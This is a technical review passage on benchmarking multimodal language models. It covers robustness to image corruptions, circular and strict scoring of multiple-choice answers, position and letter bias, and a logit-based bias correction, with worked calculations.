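The supplement to *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* gives results for 11 models on a smaller version of the benchmark, which has 50 questions per ability and is 8.4% of the size of the full set. Average accuracy was 65.0% on clean images and 60.1% on corrupted ones.

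| Corruption group | Average accuracy, % | Drop from clean, points |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 55.1 | 9.9 |
| Compression | 56.2 | 8.8 |
| Texture changes, such as sharpening | 56.7 | 8.3 |
| Noise | 58.0 | 7.0 |
| Local changes of shape | 59.3 | 5.7 |
| Covered areas | 61.5 | 3.5 |
| Weather | 61.9 | 3.1 |
| Colour | 63.2 | 1.8 |
| Geometric, whole picture | 63.9 | 1.1 |

Compression comes second here, but JPEG compression was among the mildest corruptions in the Visual Robustness Benchmark and in Usama and colleagues' two tests. The settings and methods differ, so we may not be able to conclude much about compression itself from this contrast. Still, it isn't safe to assume that models generally withstand compression.

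On corrupted images, the models averaged 69.4% on global context, 61.8% on objects and parts, 61.6% on logical reasoning, 53.6% on knowledge and 53.0% on spatial perception. These figures appear to be accuracies, not drops in accuracy. Spatial questions may score lowest because they are hard even on clean images, and determining how much corruption lowered accuracy would require clean-image scores for each group.

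Raising blur from severity 1 to severity 5 lowered the performance of DeepSeek-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, by 0.25 on objects and parts and by 0.17 on spatial perception. The losses relative to unblurred images are probably larger, since images at severity 1 are already slightly blurred. The smaller spatial loss makes intuitive sense, because heavy blur may make a dog look like a fox without hiding that it is to the left of a tree. Qiu and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism.

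They also checked whether artificial motion blur resembles real motion blur. They blurred 4,913 sharp photographs and compared both versions with photographs of real motion blur using FID, a distance between two collections of images computed from a neural network's features. The artificially blurred photographs were closer to the real ones, at a distance of 15.9, than the sharp photographs were, at 22.9, but still clearly different from them.

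In *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs*, the same group (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) later proposed sorting corruptions by whether they damage shape, texture or both, and argued that the two kinds of damage lead to different mistakes. Elastic warping is easier to place in this scheme than in the frequency account because it plainly distorts shape.

Their results on mixed corruptions also suggest that LLaVA-1.5's image encoder doesn't filter out high frequencies. The model scored 49.5% on a picture-classification test under a mixture labelled noise plus blur, but 25.1% under blur plus noise. If the labels give the order in which the corruptions were applied, the scores probably differ because blur smooths out noise that is already there, while noise added afterwards stays at full strength. An encoder that filtered out high frequencies would have removed much of the noise in both cases,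 making a 24-point gap unlikely.

### Documents, charts and tables in OCR-Robust

Reading the text in an image is often only the first step in answering a question. If someone photographs a receipt and asks what three of the items cost together, a single misread digit makes the answer wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) built OCR-Robust to test models on such questions, and describe it in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* OCR stands for optical character recognition, the reading of text from images.

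The benchmark has 812 questions in two parts. The first has 482 questions about documents, receipts, street scenes, handwriting, screenshots and written mathematics. The second has 150 questions about charts, 100 about tables and 80 about geometry diagrams. Models answer in free text, and GPT-4o judges whether answers that don't exactly match the reference have the same meaning. Human reviewers checked 367 of its judgements and disagreed with three.

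Cheng and colleagues chose the corruptions after a pilot that tested 18 candidates on six models with 100 questions. They adjusted each corruption until the image reached a set distance from the original on LPIPS, a neural-network measure of visual similarity. This made severities roughly comparable across corruption types, unlike the ImageNet-C levels.

At matched distances, the models lost on average 46% of their clean accuracy to pixelation, 45% to glass blur, 29% to motion blur, 27% to defocus blur and 24% to zoom blur. They lost 14% to impulse noise, 12% to Gaussian noise, 9% to shot noise and 2% to frost. Zoom blur was the most harmful image corruption for Chen and colleagues' models but is the least harmful of the four blurs here, so its ranking there may partly reflect harsh severity settings.

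The pilot also comes closer to testing the frequency account than anything in Usama and colleagues' study. The average loss was 31% for the four blurs and 12% for the three kinds of noise. Removing fine detail hurt reading and reasoning more than adding noise to it did, which is hard to reconcile with an encoder that makes little use of fine detail. However, LPIPS may overrate noise or underrate blur, and 100 questions is a small sample.

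Cheng and colleagues kept glass blur, motion blur, elastic warping, snow and colour shift for the benchmark, at three severities each. They excluded pixelation because it quickly makes characters unreadable. Colour shift moves the red, green and blue parts of the image apart by three to five pixels, as in a badly aligned print. The corruptions were chosen partly for how much harm they do and how well they separate models, so the average loss isn't an estimate of the loss everyday photographs would cause.

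They use three measures of robustness. With A₀ for clean accuracy and A₁ to A₁₅ for accuracy in the 15 corrupted conditions:

- relative corruption retention, RCR = mean of min(Aₖ / A₀, 1);
- worst-case retention, WCR = (lowest Aₖ) / A₀;
- corruption robustness index, CRI = cube root of (A₀ × RCR × WCR), with A₀ as a fraction.

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, has A₀ = 0.782, RCR = 0.892 and WCR = 0.624 on charts, tables and geometry. Its CRI, the cube root of the product of these three values, is 0.758.

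Cheng and colleagues report an average WCR across 18 systems of 0.826 on the first part and 0.676 on the second, though their listed results average 0.828 and 0.685. They conclude that charts and tables are much more fragile than ordinary documents. The average RCR, calculated from the same results, differs far less, at 0.94 on the first part and 0.91 on the second. Charts, tables and diagrams withstand most of the 15 conditions nearly as well as documents do, but fail badly in a few.

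Colour shift is one of the main causes of lost accuracy. At its highest severity, several models lost more than 40% of their clean accuracy on the second part. Charts and diagrams depend on thin lines, and a shift of a few pixels can split a thin black line on white into separate cyan, magenta and yellow lines. A smudged letter in a paragraph of text is easier to identify, because the surrounding words limit what it can be.

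Higher clean accuracy didn't guarantee robustness. On the second part, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had the best clean score, 78.2%, but fell to about 49% in its worst condition, while Gemini-3-Flash fell only from 71.5% to about 62%. The pattern was weaker on the first part, where the four systems with the highest clean accuracy were all among the six with the highest WCR.

Some of the other evidence depends on measuring retention rather than accuracy. InternVL3.5-14B has a higher WCR than the 38-billion-parameter version on both parts, but in the worst condition the larger model answers more questions correctly on the first part (49.9% compared with 46.8%), and the two are almost level on the second. When Qwen3-VL-8B was prompted to reason step by step about charts, tables and geometry, its WCR fell from 0.632 to 0.594, but its worst-case accuracy rose from about 31% to 45% because its clean accuracy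 rose from 49% to 76%.

Separating reading from reasoning didn't help much. Cheng and colleagues had PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a text-reading program, extract the text and pass it to GPT-5.1. On the second part, this combination had an accuracy of only 26% on clean images, and it kept 98% of that on average when the images were corrupted. Extracted text presumably leaves out much of what a chart or diagram shows, such as the height of a bar.

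Real photographs often have several corruptions at once, and testing each corruption alone doesn't predict their combined effect well. In a small experiment on the first part, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.6% to 49.0% under pixelation and snow together, almost twice the sum of the separate drops. Pixelation and elastic warping together lowered the score by less than the sum of their separate drops.

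### What an average over tasks conceals

On corrupted images in the smaller version of MLLM-IC, GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 have similar overall accuracies, 62.2% and 62.7%. GPT-4o scores 65.9% on questions that need outside knowledge, compared with 48.7% for LLaVA-1.5, but LLaVA-1.5 leads by 67.6% to 57.8% on recognising objects and parts. The overall accuracies are therefore a poor guide to choosing between them for a particular job, and either model could come out ahead with a different mix of questions.

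Averaging over corruptions hides differences in the same way. On charts, tables and geometry, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and Gemini-3-Flash both average about 70% across the 15 conditions, but their scores in their worst conditions differ by about 13 points.

Retention can also make weak models look more robust than they are. Otter, an older model with a clean accuracy of only 44.9%, keeps 93% of that accuracy on MLLM-IC, while Gemini 2.0 Flash keeps 92% of its own. *ChEF* (2023), a framework for testing multimodal models, instead measures the change in accuracy beyond random guessing. If guessing gives 25%, Otter keeps 83% of its lead over chance and Gemini keeps 88%, which reverses their order.

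An average can also include questions that don't require the image. GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of OCR-Robust's questions correctly without seeing any image. In the second part, about half of these correct answers were to geometry problems whose text already gave the necessary conditions. The combined score for charts, tables and geometry may therefore understate how much corruption hurts performance on charts and tables.

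## What changes when the answer options are reordered

Reordering the answer options shows how many of a model's correct answers depend on the position of the correct option. This matters for image corruption tests because a model that gets less information from the image has to guess more often.

### One question, asked in every rotation

Liu and colleagues introduced circular evaluation with MMBench in 2023, after noticing that models tended to prefer certain letters. The model gets the same question several times. Between passes, the first option moves to the end of the list and the letters are reassigned. A question with four options takes four passes, so each option appears in each position once. In their worked example, the question is how many apples are in a picture, and the correct answer, 4, has a different letter in each pass.

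| Pass | A | B | C | D | Right letter | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A | A |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | D | D |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | C | B |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | B | B |

The model answers correctly in three of the four rotations. Under the strict rule, which MMBench uses, it gets no credit for the question. If the scorer averages over the rotations, the model gets 0.75.

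The strict rule allows the software to stop at the first wrong answer, so it would have skipped pass 4. Stopping early skips the most passes for weak models. A model that guesses at random among four options needs only 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64, or about 1.3 passes per question, while a model that is always right needs all four. However, skipping passes makes it impossible to calculate the average over rotations.

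The table shows how the strict rule changed the scores of seven early models on the development set in MMBench's 2024 revision. The scores for one order are calculated from the strict scores and the published changes.

| Model | One order, % | Strict, % | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7 | 2.6 | −34.1 |
| VisualGLM-6B | 63.1 | 36.1 | −27.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 79.5 | 62.9 | −16.6 |
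| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.7 | 62.5 | −11.2 |
| GPT-4v | 85.1 | 74.3 | −10.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.8 | 67.2 | −8.6 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 83.8 | 79.1 | −4.7 |

OpenFlamingo v2 scored close to zero under the strict rule, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every option order. The rule also changed the ranking, putting GPT-4v 4.8 points behind InternLM-XComposer2, although it was 1.3 points ahead when only one order was used.

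Liu and colleagues see the larger gaps between models under the strict rule as an advantage. The gap between the two versions of LLaVA, for example, grew from 2.1 to 4.7 points. However, some widening is just arithmetic. Suppose two models have no preference among the options, make mistakes at random, and are right in 95% and 97% of passes. Their strict scores are 0.95⁴ and 0.97⁴, or 81.5% and 88.5%, so a 2-point gap becomes a 7-point gap.

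Under strict scoring, random guessing would still get 25% of two-option questions right, 3.7% of three-option questions and 0.4% of four-option questions. The strict rule also magnifies the effect of refusals, because one is enough to fail a question. GPT-4v refused to answer in 1.8% of passes, mostly when asked to name a celebrity. Counting every refused question as right would raise its score on the test set from 74.3% to 76.2%. Similarly, a model that declined to answer in one of four passes because a corrupted image was too blurry would fail the whole question.

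### GPT-5 under three scoring rules

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, compared the scoring rules on OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and its two smaller versions, using benchmarks of spatial understanding. SITE covers sizes, positions and viewpoints in images and videos, and its questions have varying numbers of options. They left out one large part of SITE to save time. MMSI has 1,000 four-option questions that require combining information from several images.

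| Benchmark | Model | One order, % | Average over rotations, % | Strict, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SITE | GPT-5 | 80.09 | 78.30 | 72.43 |
| SITE | GPT-5-mini | 75.94 | 69.07 | 58.30 |
| SITE | GPT-5-nano | 71.02 | 61.51 | 47.96 |
| MMSI | GPT-5 | 41.86 | 41.37 | 26.14 |
| MMSI | GPT-5-mini | 33.13 | 32.24 | 13.80 |
| MMSI | GPT-5-nano | 31.29 | 29.20 | 9.76 |

GPT-5's average over rotations is close to its score in one order on both benchmarks, but its strict score is much lower, especially on MMSI. To see why, let pⱼ be the share of questions a model gets right when the right option stands in place j, and let cⱼ be the share of questions whose right option stands there in the original test. With four options,

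- score in one order = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + c₃p₃ + c₄p₄;
- average over rotations = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) / 4;
- strict score ≤ the smallest of p₁ to p₄.

If the answer key is balanced, every cⱼ is 1/4 and the first two scores should agree, apart from chance, however biased the model is. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time when the answer is A and 50% of the time otherwise scores 60% on both, while its strict score can't exceed 50%. GPT-5's steady average therefore suggests that the original key didn't favour its preferences much, but doesn't show that it has none.

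On SITE, the averages of the two smaller models fall by 6.9 and 9.5 points. Cai and colleagues say a large fall may mean that some of the original right answers were lucky guesses. Lucky guesses could explain a fall in the strict score, but not in the average, because a random guess is as likely to be right after a rotation as before it. Either the original answer key matched the smaller models' preferences for certain answer positions, or the scoring changed the mix of questions. A change in the mix is quite possible, because Cai and colleagues count every rotation as a new question. This gives a question with six options three times the weight of one with two, and a guess is less likely to be right when there are six options.

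The paper also notes that the average can instead rise when easy questions have more options. On CoreCognition, a third benchmark, GPT-5 scored 86.60% in one order and 87.88% over all rotations. Averaging within each question first and then across questions would give every question equal weight.

### What a fall in the strict score mixes together

On MMSI, GPT-5's strict score is a further 15 points below its average score. Selection bias could explain this gap, but so could random inconsistency.

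Two models can have the same average accuracy and the same strict score even if only one has selection bias. For example, each might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly in every rotation and the other 40 correctly in three rotations out of four, for an average of 90% and a strict score of 60%. The model with selection bias misses those 40 whenever the right option is listed last. The other model has no preference, and its one mistake on each of the 40 questions occurs in a random rotation.

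Language models often generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Cai and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step before answering, which allows more variation.

Two checks would separate the causes. If each question were asked four times with the options in the same order, the first model would give the same answer each time, while the second would still give different answers. Counting mistakes by the position of the right answer would show that the first model makes more of them when that answer is last. The comparison by Cai and colleagues includes neither check.

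They conclude that one order is enough for ranking models, since the three versions of GPT-5 rank in the same order under every rule and circular evaluation requires several runs per question. This is reasonable for models as far apart as these three, but it can fail for closer ones, as GPT-4v and InternLM-XComposer2 show. Even a ranking that never changes doesn't help much with measuring an accuracy drop.

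### A simple model of guessing

A small calculation shows how the answer key can change the measured effect of corruption. Suppose a model answers a share s of the questions from evidence and always gets these right. It guesses on the rest. Let cₖ be the share of questions whose right answer is option k, as before, and gₖ the chance that a guess lands on option k. A guess is then right with probability

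M = c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + c₃g₃ + c₄g₄,

and the total is

accuracy = s + (1 − s) × M.

If corruption lowers s, accuracy falls by

drop = (s on clean images − s on corrupted images) × (1 − M).

The drop in accuracy looks smaller when more guesses succeed. For example, if corruption reduces the share of questions for which the model has the evidence it needs (s) from 0.80 to 0.60, the model loses that evidence on 20 of every 100 questions.

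| Guessing and scoring | M | Clean, % | Corrupted, % | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced key, any guessing habit | 0.25 | 85 | 70 | 15 |
| Always guesses A, A is right 40% of the time | 0.40 | 88 | 76 | 12 |
| Always guesses A, A is right 10% of the time | 0.10 | 82 | 64 | 18 |
| Always guesses A, strict circular scoring | 0 | 80 | 60 | 20 |

The loss of evidence is the same in every row, but the drop ranges from 12 to 20 points. With a balanced key, the guessing habit makes no difference, because the gₖ add up to 1 and M is always 1/4. Under strict scoring, a model that always guesses A is right in only one of the four rotations, so its guesses add nothing to its score.

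This illustration assumes that the model has either enough evidence to answer or none, whereas a real model may rule out two options and guess between the others. It also assumes that corruption removes evidence but never misleads the model, that the right answers to the guessed questions are spread over the letters in the same way as the rest, and that the model's guessing habit stays the same on corrupted images.

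If the model guesses evenly among the options on clean images but always guesses A on corrupted ones, the drop in accuracy depends heavily on how often A is correct. When A is correct 40% of the time, accuracy falls from 85% to 76%, a drop of 9 points. When A is correct 10% of the time, it falls to 64%, a drop of 21 points. The drop is still 15 points if every option is correct equally often.

Researchers often correct scores for guessing. Cai and colleagues use chance-adjusted accuracy for multiple-choice questions,

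CAA = (accuracy − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the average of 1 divided by the number of options. This is the guessing formula solved for s, with M replaced by r. In the first row of the table it works perfectly and turns 85% and 70% back into 80% and 60%. In the second row it gives 84% and 68%, a drop of 16 points, and in the third 76% and 52%, a drop of 24. The correction assumes that guesses succeed at the chance rate, so it can't repair an unbalanced key.

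The MMSI results offer a rough test of the model. Averaging over rotations puts the correct answer in each position equally often, so GPT-5's average of 41.37% implies s = (0.4137 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 21.8%. If its guesses depended only on position, its strict score should be about the same, but it is 26.1%. For GPT-5-mini, the model implies 9.7% and the strict score is 13.8%. For GPT-5-nano, the figures are 5.6% and 9.8%.

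The strict scores are all about four points too high, probably because strict scoring removes guesses based on an option's position but not those based on its content. A model that can't work out which way a camera turned may choose "left" every time, wherever "left" is listed. When "left" is correct, that guess is right in every rotation of the options and passes the strict test.

### Which places models prefer

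A table of choices by position gives a more direct view of selection bias. Each row is the position of the right answer, and each column is the position the model chose. Researchers divide each row by its total so that positions with many right answers don't count for more. In a four-option table, a model that is right 70% of the time and has no position preference has about 0.70 in each diagonal cell and about 0.10 in every other cell. If a model prefers one position, that column has high values in every row.

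Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026), in *DistortBench*, made such tables for 18 models. Their benchmark asks a model to name the corruption in a picture and its severity. They applied 27 corruptions at five severities to 100 photographs, which gives 13,500 questions, each with four options in random order. Even the best model, Qwen3.5 27B, was right only 61.9% of the time. The majority vote of three people with imaging experience was right 65.7% of the time on a sample.

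Most of the models spread their choices fairly evenly over the four answer positions. The exception is Qwen2-VL 7B, an older model with 36.7% accuracy, which strongly favours C and D. Goyal and colleagues suspect that it has difficulty with the required answer format. But nearly all of its answers were readable, so the difficulty would have to be in choosing a letter rather than writing one. Low accuracy alone doesn't seem to explain the bias either, because Gemma3 4B scored even lower, at 33.7%, and Goyal and colleagues don't single it out for position bias.

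Because the options were shuffled, the preference for C and D should have had little effect on Qwen2-VL's total score. On a test whose right answers were mostly C and D, the same model could have scored much higher.

DistortBench can't show whether corruption strengthens position bias in ordinary VQA, because its task is to recognise the corruption itself. Stronger corruption often makes this easier. GPT-5.4's accuracy, for example, rises from 38.4% at the lowest severity to 72.9% at the highest.

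*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports more widespread preferences. Its benchmark, ContraSense, has 4,698 five-option questions about generated pictures of unlikely scenes, such as a burning ice cube. Lin, Su and colleagues added up each column of the position table for eight models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. If a model has no preference, each sum should be close to 1.

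| Model | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.06 | 1.31 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 1.04 | 1.32 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.75 | 0.52 |

Dividing an option's sum by five gives the share of the time a model would choose that option if right answers were spread evenly. GPT-4.1 would choose A or C 52% of the time, instead of the expected 40%, and E 13% of the time. All eight models choose E less often than the expected 20%. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because models saw few questions with a fifth option in training, but they don't test that explanation.

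The paper also claims that the bias persists in stronger models and is more stable in them. GPT-4.1 has the highest benchmark score and clear preferences among the options, so better performance doesn't guarantee an even spread of answers. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the second-highest score and the most even spread of the eight models, so the results don't show that bias becomes more stable as models improve.

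Two design choices weaken the evidence. When the software found no letter in a model's answer, it recorded "A", which inflates the count for A but can't explain why models choose C more often than B or E. More seriously, Lin and colleagues did not reorder the options. A language model wrote the options, and if it tended to put its least convincing distractor last, models would choose E less often because of its content. Rotating the options would test this, though it would not separate position bias from letter bias.

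### Clues that reordering leaves in place

Some flaws lie in the options themselves and move with them. DistortBench has one. For each question, Goyal and colleagues combined the right answer with three kinds of distractor: the same corruption at another severity, another corruption at the same severity, and an option that differs in both. Their example offers:

- Gaussian blur, level 1
- Lens blur, level 3
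- Gaussian blur, level 3
- JPEG, level 5

The third option is correct, and it is the only one that shares its corruption with one alternative and its severity with another. Someone who noticed this pattern could often answer without the picture, whatever the order of the options. The human scores suggest that people don't rely on the pattern much. A no-image baseline would help determine whether models do, which is currently unknown.

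Other clues need the picture but not the question. If the options for the photograph of a woman with an umbrella are phone, umbrella, shopping bag and cup, and only the umbrella is in view, a model can choose it without reading the question. Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025) call this easy-option bias in *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*. The term refers to a flaw in the test, not a model's preference for a letter or position. The model picks the umbrella in every rotation, so even strict circular scoring gives it full marks. A no-image baseline can also miss the flaw, because the shortcut depends on the image.

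Zhang and colleagues removed the questions from six benchmarks, three with images and three with videos, and gave five models only the pictures and the options. The models averaged 51.57%, compared with 61.11% when they also had the questions. The researchers then used CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches a picture, to choose the option that best matched each picture. This was right 42.1% of the time, whereas guessing would be right 20% of the time with five options and 25% with four, so the correct options tended to fit the pictures better than the distractors did.

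They also report that easy-option bias affects more than 80% of questions, but they count a question as affected if any one of the five models gets it right without seeing the question. This makes the figure less dramatic than it sounds, because with five options, at least one of five models guessing independently would be right 1 − (4/5)⁵ = 67% of the time. It is more informative to count only the questions that all five models got right, which was 27% on NExT-QA, a benchmark of questions about videos. Independent guessing would produce only 0.03%, and even five models that always made the same guess would all be right only 20% of the time.

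This flaw can hide the damage that corruption does. For example, moderate blur may make it impossible to see which hand holds an umbrella while leaving the umbrella recognisable. If the question asks about the hand but only one option mentions an object in the picture, a model can still choose that option by recognising the umbrella, so accuracy may hardly fall.

The remedy is to write better distractors. Zhang and colleagues built a tool for this called GroundAttack. A vision-language model first describes the picture, and a language model then uses the description, the question and the right answer to write 128 wrong answers. The tool sorts these into four groups by meaning and keeps the one in each group that best matches the picture.

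With the new distractors, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on NExT-QA fell from 62.3% to 25.6% when the question was withheld, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. Its accuracy with the question fell from 79.6% to 50.4%. On MMStar, an image benchmark, its accuracy without the question fell only from 40.0% to 33.1%, so some clues remained.

The lower scores when the question is included are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues did not systematically check the new distractors with human participants, and a distractor written to fit both the picture and the question may sometimes be correct. Some of the 29-point fall on NExT-QA could therefore come from questions that now have two defensible answers.

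## Letter and position preferences on hard questions, and how to correct them

Counting how often models choose each position shows that some models favour certain options, but not whether they favour the letter or the position, or whether the preference grows as questions get harder. Difficulty matters for corruption tests because a hard question about a clear picture and an ordinary question about a blurred one both leave a model with weak evidence. Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, studied both issues on clear pictures, then tried to subtract the preference from the models' scores.

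### Questions at three levels of difficulty

The benchmark covers 10,649 classes from six image collections: 200 bird species, 120 dog breeds, 70 aircraft variants, 196 car models, 101 dishes and 9,962 species from iNaturalist. Each question shows a picture and asks which of four descriptions matches the object. The difficulty depends on the distractors, which are the wrong descriptions. For a picture of a blackbird, they describe things like vehicles or food in an easy question, other birds in a medium one, and the most similar birds in a hard one.

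Atabuzzaman and colleagues measured the similarity between descriptions with CLIP's text encoder, which turns each description into a vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For birds, the average similarity between the right description and the distractors is 0.22 on easy questions, 0.43 on medium ones and 0.85 on hard ones. For aircraft, it reaches 0.94 on hard questions.

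Every question has one version that names the class in each option and another that gives only the description. With three difficulty levels and two versions, each class has six questions, for a total of 63,894. The right answers are spread fairly evenly over the letters. Among the 400 medium and hard bird questions without names, A is right 112 times, B 90, C 94 and D 104. The smallest sets are less even. For example, D is right for only 11 of the 70 easy aircraft questions.

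### Separating the letter from the place

*PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering from research papers, describes a system that chose D for 22 of 50 questions. D was always the last option, so either the letter or its position could have caused this.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues separated letter preference from position preference by asking each question again with the labels reversed, so that "A" marked the last option and "D" the first.

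On the bird questions without names, the models chose fairly evenly when the questions were easy and less evenly when they were hard:

- LLaVA-1.5-13B chose "A" nearly three times as often as it was right on hard questions, in both label orders. This is letter bias.
- InternVL2.5-8B stayed close to the true distribution on easy and medium questions, and moderately favoured "A" on hard ones.
- Qwen2.5-VL-3B slightly favoured "A" on easier questions, even on the last line. On hard questions with reversed labels, it chose "D", on the first line, far too often.

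The paper's main text says Qwen2.5-VL-3B preferred "C" on hard questions in the normal order, but its figure captions say "A", so the actual preference is unclear. The model simply prefers the first line if the captions are right, but letter and position must interact in a more complicated way if the text is right.

LLaVA answered "A" to almost three-quarters of the hard questions. "A" is right for about a quarter of them, so the model's accuracy could not have been much above 50% even if all its other answers had been correct. Its actual accuracy was 37.5%.

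### When reversed labels lower accuracy

Reversing the labels also changed how many questions the models got right. The table gives accuracy on the bird questions without names, first with the labels in normal order and then reversed.

| Model | Easy, % | Medium, % | Hard, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.4 / 99.0 | 64.9 / 63.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 100.0 / 100.0 | 98.7 / 99.1 | 62.2 / 61.0 |
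| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100.0 / 92.6 | 99.1 / 88.6 | 61.8 / 46.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 100.0 / 94.7 | 91.8 / 82.8 | 37.5 / 34.7 |

The paper describes LLaVA as the most sensitive to the reversal, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy usually drops more. It falls from 100% to 70.3% on easy dog questions without names, and from 98.0% to 43.1% on medium aircraft questions with names.

Selection bias alone doesn't explain these losses well. In the normal order, a preference for "A" and a preference for the first line both favour the same option, yet the model answered every easy dog question correctly. When the labels are reversed, the two preferences favour different options, which should make each easier to overcome, unless they had been cancelling each other out. The model may instead recognise the right line but reply with the letter that normally belongs there, such as "C" for the third line when its label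 is "B".

That kind of mistake could also distort the test for letter bias. A model that prefers the first line but answers "A" for it, even when the line has a different label, would appear to prefer the letter. LLaVA got 94.7% of the easy bird questions right with reversed labels, so it could usually match labels to lines, at least when the answer was obvious.

Replacing the letters with numbers didn't remove the preference. LLaVA favoured "1" whether the labels ran from 1 to 4 or from 4 to 1, and its accuracy on hard bird questions without names fell from 37.5% to 27.0%, close to chance. This suggests that LLaVA prefers whichever label normally comes first, not just the letter "A".

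*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) suggests instead that text-only models prefer "A" because it often begins English sentences. Small models preferred "I" when the labels included both "A" and "I", as this explanation would predict. It explains LLaVA's preference for "1" less well. In the same study, using letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, somewhat reduced letter bias but increased position bias.

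### Subtracting the preference from the logits

Atabuzzaman and colleagues' correction needs no retraining, but it does need access to the model's logits for the four labels. It has three steps.

First, the model answers several prompts that have no meaningful content, with the options in random order, and its distributions over the option labels are averaged. The same step is repeated on a random 10% of the real questions. On the prompts without content, an unbiased model should give each of the four labels a probability of about 25%.

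Second, they centre each average by subtracting its mean, which is always 0.25 with four options. The mean of the two centred vectors is the bias vector B. A positive entry in B means that the model favours that label.

Third, they correct the logits L for each question:

L′ = L − m × B,

where m = 1 / (1 + exp(conf − 2)) and conf = max(L) − mean(L).

The multiple m shrinks as the model's confidence, conf, grows. It is 0.5 when conf is 2 and about 0.02 when conf is 6, so the correction mostly affects uncertain answers.

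Suppose the logits are L = (2.0, 1.8, 1.0, 0.8) and the bias vector is B = (0.30, −0.05, −0.10, −0.15), which corresponds to average probabilities of 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. The mean logit is 1.4, so conf is 0.6 and m is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4)), or about 0.80.

| Option | L | m × B | L′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| B | 1.8 | −0.04 | 1.84 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.08 | 1.08 |
| D | 0.8 | −0.12 | 0.92 |

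The answer changes from A to B. If A's logit had been 2.2, A would still have won.

### Gains and losses

Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested the correction on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using five pictures per class and every collection except iNaturalist. They left out easy questions and most settings where accuracy was already 98% or higher. The table gives the average change in accuracy across collections, calculated from their results, with the lowest and highest changes in brackets.

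| Questions | LLaVA-1.5-13B, points | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, points |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, names shown | +11.7 (2.8 to 21.3) | not reported |
| Medium, names hidden | +5.4 (1.7 to 10.3) | +0.1 (−0.6 to 1.0) |
| Hard, names shown | +3.8 (0.0 to 6.5) | +0.8 (−0.7 to 1.8) |
| Hard, names hidden | +2.4 (1.1 to 3.4) | +1.0 (0.3 to 1.8) |

LLaVA gained most on medium dog questions with names, where accuracy rose from 45.0% to 66.3%. The correct answers were spread so evenly across the options that a change in how LLaVA guessed would hardly have affected accuracy by itself. LLaVA must therefore often have had evidence for the right description, but its preference outweighed that evidence.

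LLaVA's average gains were about twice as large when names were shown as when they were hidden, although the paper says the method helps particularly with hidden names because the bias is stronger there. LLaVA also gained more on medium questions than on hard ones, even though its preference for "A" was strongest on hard ones. This makes sense if the model can barely distinguish the right answer from three similar descriptions, because removing the bias then only replaces one guess with another.

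The evidence for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is weaker. Its gain of 0.57 points on hard aircraft questions with names is 2 more correct answers out of 350, and its loss of 0.70 points on hard bird questions with names is 7 fewer out of 1,000. Ten of its 13 results are gains, but most are too small to be strong evidence individually.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues also had a language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrite some of the questions in a more natural style. LLaVA gained between 1.2 and 5.0 points on these. The rewritten questions need to be checked for how often each letter is correct, because *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that models writing multiple-choice questions tend to put the right answer in favoured positions. If "A" were rarely right, any method that steers LLaVA away from "A" would raise its score.

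All the corrected scores come from the normal label order. The paper also claims more consistent answers when the options are reordered, but it gives no corrected scores for the reversed labels to support this.

### How much the correction can remove

The method subtracts probabilities from logits, which are on a different scale. Two entries of B can differ by at most 1, and m can't exceed 0.88, so the correction can change the gap between two options by at most 0.88 logits. For every LLaVA answer that it corrected, the correct option's logit must have been less than 0.88 below that of the option LLaVA originally chose.

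Real preferences can be much larger. If a model without useful evidence gives A 55% and B 20%, A leads by ln(0.55 / 0.20), or about 1.0 logit. The correction in the example above removes only 0.28 logits. If the model gives A 97% and the other options 1% each, A's lead is 4.6 logits. This lead raises the confidence measure, conf, to 3.4, which lowers m to 0.19. The correction then removes less than 0.2 logits, even though the lead comes entirely from bias.

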